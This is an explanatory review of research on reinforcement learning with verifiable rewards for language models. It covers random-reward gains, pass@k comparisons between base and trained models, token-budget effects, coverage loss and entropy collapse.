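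Chat templates cause a similar problem. These fixed markers separate a user's question from the model's reply, and a base model may never have learned to use them. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that leaving out the template can improve Qwen2.5's performance in mathematics. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the official template sharply lowers the base models' scores. They also found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it had reached without the template.

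Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers on these grounds in 2025. They argued that if training really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the starting model when the starting model has a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

Low starting scores probably explain much of the size of the gains, including some of the 29.1 points gained with correct rewards. They don't explain how random rewards lead a model to the right format, so this explanation still needs a mechanism, such as clipping, that shifts the model toward that format.

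### Does the model have to be strong already?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right. Suppose that $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. They measure the damage from random marking as the reward, relative to the group average, that the correct rollouts should have received but did not. On average it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

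With 16 rollouts, the damage is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This fits the team's observation that training is smoother for models that start near 70% accuracy than for those near 50%. But the formula can't explain why scores rise, because the average damage equals the entire signal that correct marking would have given, leaving no useful signal on average. The damage is also the same 1.75 when only 2 rollouts are correct as when 14 are.

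The experiments support the idea better. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning examples, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 training steps with random rewards and no clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and even the 7-billion-parameter version stopped benefiting when the team trained it on harder AIME problems.

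Random rewards can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family. Contamination could still be involved, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples show signs of having seen MATH-500. Some of the gain could also have come from learning to finish within the token limit, because models distilled from R1 write long responses and the team stopped rollouts at 8,192 tokens.

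### Random rewards as a test of dormant ability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the model-strength account more directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly after it began a further stage on more focused, higher-quality data. They trained both on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each source of rollouts. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems.

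| Version that wrote the rollouts | Mean gain of earlier version (points) | Mean gain of later version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from either set. The number of correct rollouts can't explain this, because both versions learned from the same ones. Memorised answers can't explain it either, because the problems were new. Something in the later version made it easier to improve.

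In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Training on meaningless questions can apparently bring out useful behavior if the prompt indicates the kind of task.

Mao and colleagues suggest using random rewards to detect abilities that a model has but seldom uses. They followed OLMo 2 through its development:

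| Stage of training | Mean gain with correct rewards (points) | Mean gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Start of the focused stage | Not given | 26.8 |

The 26.8-point gain is an average over eight runs that varied widely, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. This variation suggests how training can help even when its average push on the model is zero. The model started at 13.5%, so a random change could lower its score by at most 13.5 points but raise it by up to 86.5, and a few lucky runs can raise the average. Identifying those runs requires correct answers, however, so a developer without them couldn't simply keep the best model.

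The probe also gives inconsistent results. Across 12 versions from the focused stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points for only three. A large average gain is good evidence of dormant ability, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

### When weak supervision works

Developers rarely want to train on coin tosses, but they often have few problems or unreliable answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied when models can still learn from these. In one experiment, they trained models on just eight mathematics problems and noted when the training reward first came within 1% of its maximum:

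| Starting model | Step at which reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then | Gain on hard science problems by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Llama learned to solve the eight problems fastest but improved least on other problems. Qwen's gains on MATH-500 are suspect because of contamination and low starting scores, but the science results suggest the same conclusion.

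Whether a model's written steps supported its final answer predicted the outcome better than how varied its responses were. Llama often reached the right answer through steps that didn't justify it, which suggests that it had memorised the answers to the training problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the outcome.

The team then fine-tuned a Llama base model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model could now learn from few problems, from wrong labels and from rewards based on its own outputs. Fine-tuning on final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect, while extra pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit of the worked reasoning. As in Gandhi's experiments with Countdown, Llama's disadvantage came from its earlier training, which developers could change.

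Reward errors also affect some models more than others. If a verifier randomly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the useful signal is multiplied by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. Flipping 40% of rewards therefore leaves a fifth of the signal, and flipping half leaves none. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a study in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. At 50% it did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

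### What happened to the field's evidence

Qwen models were free to download, good at mathematics and small enough for university labs, so researchers used them for much of their RLVR work. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains from random rewards unresolved, and note that the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

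Memorisation of test problems casts more doubt on some earlier findings than on others. ByteDance's DAPO comparison used one Qwen2.5 model and AIME 2024, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B could complete 13% of that exam's problems when given 60% of the text. The comparison between recipes may still hold, since every run started from the same model, but it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from better reasoning. *Tricks or Traps* used Qwen3 instead, but Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation there. The Countdown experiments are less doubtful, since Gandhi's team changed the behaviour of a Llama model directly and measured the result. DeepSeek's main results are also less doubtful, because they come from a different base model and R1 did well on an exam held after its release.

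The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control. Gupta and Joshi also recommend using test problems newer than the model and checking for memorisation. By these standards, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not evidence that a new reward works, because random rewards can produce the same gain.

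## Can the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

The gains from random rewards suggest that some models could solve many test problems before reinforcement learning but seldom did. A single attempt per problem usually can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries from one that never succeeds, so Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

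*DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern in 2024 for one fine-tuned model on two mathematics tests. Yue's team found it across several model families and subjects, and concluded that current RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, named the paper one of three runners-up for its best paper awards. Much of the later dispute centers on this paper, and most of the objections concern how to interpret its measurements.

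### The comparison

Most of the trained models were ones that other teams had released:

| Subject | Starting model | Trained version | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Code-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
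| Programming | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The team's own | MathVista, MathVision |

The starting models for mathematics had not been fine-tuned, but those for programming and image problems had, because reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model tends to be unstable on those problems.

The team sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and allowed most of them 16,384 tokens per answer. It drew between 128 and 1,024 answers to each mathematics problem. The base and trained models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples. The lack of examples put the base models at a disadvantage, since they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but they still produced good ones with enough attempts.

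On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised the score by nearly 30 points at small $k$, but the base model still overtook the trained model at larger $k$. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

Training makes a model's answers less varied, and variety helps at large $k$, so using one temperature for both models could put the trained model at a disadvantage. To test this, the team raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's.

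### Why the curves cross

Two invented problems show how a model can improve on average and still lose coverage. Suppose the base model solves them with chances 0.30 and 0.02 per attempt, and the trained model with chances 0.90 and 0.001. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a model's two chances, its score is

$$\text{pass@}k=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p_1)^k\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p_2)^k\big]$$

| Attempts ($k$) | Base model | Trained model |
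|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

After a few attempts, the trained model has little left to gain on the easier problem, and further improvement depends almost entirely on a rare success on the harder one. The base model overtakes it at the seventh attempt. By 4,096 attempts, the trained model has nearly caught up, because its chance of solving the harder problem on any one attempt is small but not zero.

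Sharpening alone would not make the curves cross. If training had left the harder problem at 0.02, the trained model would have stayed level or ahead at every $k$. A genuine crossing means training made at least one problem harder for the model. The model could still have gained new abilities, because it could learn to solve one problem while losing the ability to solve two others. Checking for this requires comparing which problems each model solves.

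Yue and colleagues list the problems each model solved on two tests. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Some of the apparent losses may be due to chance. In the invented example, the trained model would fail all 256 attempts at the harder problem 77% of the time.

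The base model's successes could also have come from memory, since Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many of the public test problems. But the curves also crossed for Llama-3.1-8B, which could complete almost none of the MATH-500 or AIME 2024 problems when Wu's team tested it for memorisation.

### Would the base model have written the same answers?

Solving the same problem doesn't require the same reasoning, so Yue's team also measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model. The measure, perplexity, comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in a response:

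$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and from its trained version. They then measured the perplexity of each response under the base model. Perplexity is lower when text is more predictable to the model, and it would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1. The trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's responses. The researchers concluded that the base model was already capable of the reasoning in the trained model's responses.

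This is the weakest part of the paper's evidence. The test uses only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the one that matters. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one inspired step, and the base model gives the token that begins it a one-in-a-million chance. The perplexity of the whole response would be only 1.4% higher than if the base model had been certain of that token. A trained model's response will also look predictable if it restates the question or spells out routine algebra, however the model found the key step. The test shows that training did not produce an unfamiliar style of writing, a weaker conclusion than the paper's.

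### Six algorithms, similar results

Yue and colleagues also checked whether a better algorithm might add abilities that GRPO did not. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested the trained models on 821 other problems from the collection and on MATH-500. One of the six, ReMax, was not in the earlier comparisons. It uses the reward of the model's most predictable response as its baseline.

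| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
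| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The algorithms differ very little. The team treats the base model's pass@256 as roughly the score that perfect sharpening would reach in one attempt. Every algorithm falls more than 40 points short of that score on the Omni-MATH test problems. The target is probably too high, because it counts problems that the base model got right by luck, but the models could clearly improve a lot without gaining any new abilities.

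The same numbers fit poorly with the team's broader claim, on the project's website, that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark "without exception". At 256 attempts, all six trained models, one per algorithm, scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500, and three of them did so on Omni-MATH. The leads are tiny (one point on MATH-500 is five problems), and the curves might still cross at larger $k$, so the safer conclusion is that these runs barely changed coverage. Coverage clearly fell only with more training, when GRPO's pass@256 on Omni-MATH dropped from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450.

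### Distillation

Distillation gave a different result. Yue's team compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses and with Oat-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every $k$. It solved problems that the base model did not solve in the same number of attempts, so by the standard the team applied to reinforcement learning, distillation had added abilities.

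DeepSeek had already found that distillation gave a smaller model a higher pass@1 than reinforcement learning did, and the new comparison shows that the advantage extends to coverage. The likely reason is that a model in a reinforcement learning run learns only from its own attempts, so a solution it never samples can't be rewarded, whereas a distilled model learns from text it might never have written.

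The comparison is still not a clean test of the two methods. R1 is far larger than the student, so it gave the student access to knowledge that practice on a few thousand problems could not supply. R1 also gained some of its skill from reinforcement learning. If that training only sharpened what DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do, then distillation passed on the large model's existing abilities. If it did more, then some of distillation's apparent power came from reinforcement learning. Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base at large $k$ would help show which is true, and Yue's team said on its website that it was working on this.

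### Does the base model just guess?

Lucky guesses can inflate coverage, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues offer several replies. The curves crossed on programming problems too, where guessing hardly ever works. Many MATH-500 answers contain roots or fractions, which are also hard to guess. For the mathematics problems, the team read the reasoning itself, focusing on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts:

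| Test | Base model: problems with a valid solution | Trained model: problems with a valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The team left out a seventh AIME problem that the base model had answered, because they couldn't decide whether the model's reasoning was valid. The GSM8K result is reassuring, but GSM8K contains school-level word problems. Six AIME problems are too few to draw much of a conclusion about the harder cases, where guessing matters most.

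*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Its metric, CoT-Pass@k, is calculated like pass@k, except that an attempt counts as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each chain of thought several times.

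The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that ByteDance had trained from it using DAPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue's team had found, but on CoT-Pass@k it stayed behind on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ends. There was little difference on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found valid solutions to those problems. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, and Wen's team suggests that DAPO's training problems, all mathematics with whole-number answers, had prepared it poorly for that benchmark.

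So ordinary pass@k missed an advantage that the trained model had on hard, recent problems. The size of that advantage depends on the judge. Suppose the base model writes one valid solution in 1,024 attempts and the trained model writes 300. If the judge wrongly rejects one valid solution from each, the base model is counted as failing the problem, while the trained model's result barely changes. Wrongly accepting flawed solutions favours the base model, because it produces more of them. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require one, most or all of the judge's verdicts to be favourable. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but they studied only one main pair of models.

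The answer also depends on what counts as valid reasoning. Yue's team presents a Qwen2.5-7B response as an example of correct reasoning on an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own four items. The four ownership counts add up to 2,024, but the model writes 1,924. It then subtracts 805 where it should subtract 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A judge checking only whether the model found the right method would accept this solution, but one checking every step would reject it. If many of the base model's rare successes contain such errors, then part of what training adds is accuracy in carrying out a method the model already had.

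Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer should improve the reasoning. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts with valid reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that valid reasoning ends in a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. With large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{valid}]=\frac{(1-q)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{flawed}]=-\frac{q(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

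where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $q=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, valid rollouts get $+1.46$ on average and flawed ones $-0.36$. Valid reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever it is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to the right answer.

The argument is sound, but it describes sharpening, because it applies only if the model already writes some valid solutions and doesn't explain where a new one would come from. It also doesn't rule out flawed reasoning surviving the training. When Wen's team repeated the DAPO training, the model's answers to most of the easier training problems were almost always right after 180 steps, but many of those right answers still came from faulty reasoning.

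### How many attempts count as "cannot"?

A language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so under plain sampling it could in principle write any solution. If a "new" solution were one the base model had no chance of writing, training could never produce one. Critics instead argued from the same fact that a base model's success at large $k$ means nothing, since even random typing would eventually solve every problem.

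Yue's team answers that the size of the chance matters. Picking 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would produce a given solution about once in $10^{895}$ attempts, whereas base models solved most of the problems within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The team also suggests that reinforcement learning with millions of rollouts might find a solution that the base model writes once in $10^4$ or $10^5$ attempts, but would be unlikely to find one that it writes once in $10^{10}$. If all of R1-Zero's roughly 5.3 million rollouts had gone to a single problem with a one in $10^{10}$ chance of success per attempt, the probability of at least one success would have been about 1 in 1,900.

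Any claim that a model cannot solve a problem should therefore state how many attempts the model was given, because the conclusion can depend on that number. Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron project reported that its trained model had solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model, a distilled one, had failed in 64 attempts. When Yue's team sampled the starting model for longer, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. So on these four problems, reinforcement learning had not added anything that the starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Someone who runs each model only once per problem would still notice a very large difference between them.

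Long tasks make the choice of standard matter even more. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete it 82% of the time. No single step is new, so this is sharpening at the level of steps. But the base model would almost certainly fail 1,024 attempts, so at the level of the task the ability is new. (Whether reinforcement learning can actually teach models to combine skills in this way is a matter for experiment.)

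The team's claims vary in strength. On its website, the team says that a trained model still can't solve a problem if the base model can't, but the LiveCodeBench exception contradicts this. On the same page, it says that it does not claim reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and that larger models and more data might change the outcome. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues said that current training "rarely" expands what a model can solve, which is the wording that best fits their data.

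### Running out of tokens

A model can also fail because it reaches the token budget before giving an answer, even if its reasoning was going well. A trained model that has learned to finish sooner will then score higher without reasoning any better.

*What Outcome RL Buys*, by the independent researcher Shan Yang, measures how often this happens. The October 2026 study compares 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. It divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

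- Finishing is the part that comes from completing more, or fewer, answers within the budget.
- Reliability is the part that comes from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the part that comes from problems the starting model could not solve.

Leaving reach aside, pass@1 is the share of attempts that finish, $f$, times the share of finished attempts that are right, $a$. The change from training then splits exactly:

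$$f_{\text{RL}}\,a_{\text{RL}}-f_{\text{base}}\,a_{\text{base}}=\underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}}-f_{\text{base}})\,a_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(a_{\text{RL}}-a_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

For example, if training raises the share of answers that finish from 60% to 90% and the accuracy of finished answers from 80% to 82%, the score rises from 48.0% to 73.8%. Of that gain, 24.6 points come from finishing more answers and 1.2 from higher accuracy.

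Yang measures reach by adding up the trained model's success rates on the problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Eight failures can be bad luck, so Yang subtracts the same sum with the models swapped, then divides by the number of problems. A trained model that starts solving some problems but stops solving about as many others therefore has a reach of about zero.

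With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of it disappeared when the starting models were given more tokens. On problems where the trained models had gained by finishing within 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

The results were different at the token budgets the developers had used in training. In 16 of the 20 pairings, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers, and training added an average of 3.2 points through reliability and only 0.2 through finishing. In the other four, the starting model often ran out of tokens, and finishing added 7.8 points. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all 20 pairings on the main physics set, and at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets.

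Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Yang gave the starting model another 56 attempts at 121 of them, and it solved 87. For most of the rest, either the gap between the models disappeared when Yang sampled again, or the answers differed only in form. After further reading, 5 of the 144 still showed a real difference in physics. Where a trained model was only right more often, its decisive step nearly always appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts. The starting model often wrote down the step but failed to carry it through. A language model did most of this reading, and a person made limited checks.

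*What Outcome RL Buys* supports Yue's conclusion with a different method, but its low figure for reach depends partly on the definition. A problem counts toward reach only if the starting model finished all eight attempts. Between a tenth and a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished, and the study counts these as changed behaviour. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of these problems that the trained models got right. Reach is also a net change in average accuracy, so losses on other problems can offset gains from new abilities, and a problem that the model now solves one time in ten adds very little.

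The choice of models also limits the result. Eighteen of the 20 had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all 20 started from models that already wrote long chains of thought, often because DeepSeek had distilled them from R1. If distillation had already widened the range of problems these models could solve, reinforcement learning may have had less to add. The main physics set also leaves out some of the hardest problems because it excludes any that another 8-billion-parameter model never solved. However, reach stayed low on a harder set without that filter.

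ProRL v2, which Nvidia trained for 3,000 steps on a mixture that included science problems, accounts for two of the five confirmed physics successes. If its starting model's unfinished problems counted as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points. No other model that Yang rechecked this way would exceed 2 points.

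## Why does training often narrow the range of problems solved?

When Yue's team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 450 steps, the model lost about five points of coverage on Omni-MATH. The reward doesn't obviously explain this, since a rare correct answer receives the same reward as a common one. Researchers have attributed such losses to rare correct answers that never appear during training, feedback that makes likely answers likelier, and a collapse in entropy. In an idealised version of the training, however, the model would not lose any coverage.

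### What ideal training would do

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem that the trained model's support, the set of correct responses with nonzero probability, lies within the base model's. This is because training reinforces only responses that the model samples.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this rules nothing out for real language models, which give every correct response a nonzero probability. They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which a response is unlikely to turn up in training. A second theorem limits how far training can raise the probability of such a response, but the limit is loose. It includes the term $\sqrt{2\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed KL divergence from the base model. With $\delta=0.01$, that term alone is 0.14, so the theorem would allow a response's probability to rise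 from below 0.01% to 14%.

Neither theorem explains why a model would lose problems. An appendix to the paper shows that ideal training wouldn't. If the base model solves a problem with probability $c$, the exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every correct response by

$$\frac{w}{1-c+wc}\geq 1$$

where $w\geq1$ grows as the penalty weakens. With $c=0.1$ and $w=9$, the factor is 5 and the success rate rises to 50%. No correct response becomes rarer, so pass@k can't fall at any $k$. Entropy need not fall either, although an early version of the paper claimed that it must. If the problem has just one right and one wrong response, the same update takes their probabilities from 10% and 90% to an even split.

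Real training does lose problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues compared released models with the models they started from, with up to 8,192 attempts per question:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
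| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but most of the losses are small. Phi-4 gained 16 questions and lost 23, or 1% of those its starting model could solve. That difference could easily be chance, since a model may solve a very hard question in one test and miss it in the next. ProRL gained 36 and lost 163, or 6%, which chance can't explain. On a set of puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 30% whether it had 2 attempts at each puzzle or 1,024, while its starting model went from 4% to 40%.

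The base model's limited support may explain why training adds few solutions, but the loss of existing solutions must come from the ways real training departs from the ideal.

### Rare successes that training never sees

If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one. The other 85% of groups contribute nothing to the update, but this alone doesn't push the model toward wrong answers. When a group contains a single success, GRPO reinforces it strongly, so the average update still favours the solution.

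The model keeps changing before any rollout contains the rare solution to a harder problem. All problems share the same parameters, so training on easier problems shifts the model toward the methods that suit them. If this shift makes the rare solution too unlikely to be sampled, the algorithm cannot reinforce it.

Under an ordinary training schedule, a model can easily go without a single correct rollout on a hard problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 20 passes through its training problems, with 8 rollouts per problem in each pass, or about 160 attempts per problem. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the model would never produce a correct rollout for 20% of such problems. If it stayed at 0.2%, the model would never produce one for 73% of them.

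*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) predicts that training will mostly cause losses on problems that the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Easier problems are solved often enough during training for their solutions to be reinforced, and the base model is already unlikely to solve harder ones even in many attempts. In a test on 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 for the middle group by 39 points, and the model lost the ability to solve an average of 654 problems in that group.

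The prediction is plausible, but Zhou's data need independent confirmation. The paper counts 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, fewer than the 654 it reports for one level. Also, the four Omni-MATH and MATH-500 scores for one of Zhou's 1,000-update GRPO runs are exactly the same as those Yue's team published for a 150-step run. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match on all four.

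### Likely answers become likelier

Training can also make a rare solution rarer when the model does sample it. Consider a simplified model in which every complete response $y$ has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability $\pi(y)$. The average policy gradient update changes each score in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $J$ is the overall chance of a correct response. The factor $\pi(y)$ is there because the model has to sample a response before the algorithm can reinforce it.

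Suppose one correct solution has probability 0.20, another has 0.02, and many different wrong responses share the rest. The first solution's score rises ten times as fast as the second's. Since the probabilities must add to 1, the second solution becomes less likely even though it is correct and the overall success rate is rising. The ideal update would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

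If two methods both solve a problem, training the model to prefer the first more strongly can't lower pass@k on that problem, because any correct answer counts. Coverage falls if the model carries this stronger preference over to another problem that only the second method solves.

More practice on problems the model can already solve adds to this risk and does little for coverage. A small increase in a problem's success rate $p$ raises its pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k=256$, the multiplier is about 20 at $p=1\%$ but only 0.0005 at $p=5\%$. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call such practice overtraining. In their training run, the share of groups with at least 7 correct rollouts out of 8 rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

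The team then restricted training to problems with a particular number of correct rollouts out of 8. Training only on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, while training on problems with more correct rollouts tended to lower it. The model could learn from groups with no correct rollouts here because the team gave every wrong rollout a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average reward.

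### Entropy collapse

As a model comes to prefer fewer responses, its entropy falls. At one position in a text, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. It is zero if the model always picks the same token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers act to maintain it. Across eleven models from four families, *The Entropy Mechanism* reports that 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual gain. The team fitted the relation between entropy and test score $R$ with

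$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and setup. The score rises as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, when entropy hits zero. For example, with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.7$, lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.16 to 0.37, and using up the rest raises it to 0.50. A developer could therefore estimate the ceiling from the early part of a run.

Cui's team also derived why entropy falls. Apart from a factor for the step size, one update changes it by approximately

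$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,A\big)$$

The change in entropy during training depends on the covariance between how likely a choice already was and its advantage. Reinforcing a likely choice lowers entropy, and reinforcing an unlikely one raises it. Likely choices tend to have higher advantages, so entropy keeps falling, and learning may stop when it runs out. In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a model trained with GRPO had lost most of its entropy by about step 175, and its test scores levelled off at about the same point.

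The fitted relation no longer holds when developers act to maintain entropy. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy from 43% to 61%, while token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and the entropy of final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61. A model can therefore vary its wording more while reaching fewer distinct answers, so token entropy is a poor measure of coverage. Answer entropy is also an imperfect measure, because a model that is always right gives only one answer to each problem.

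A model's scores can fall along with its entropy. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained with 5.8 passes of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO. Between steps 50 and 200, entropy collapsed, the rollouts in each group became nearly identical, and the learning signal almost disappeared. Pass@10 fell from 52.7% to 17.6%, and pass@1 from 8.5% to 2.0%.

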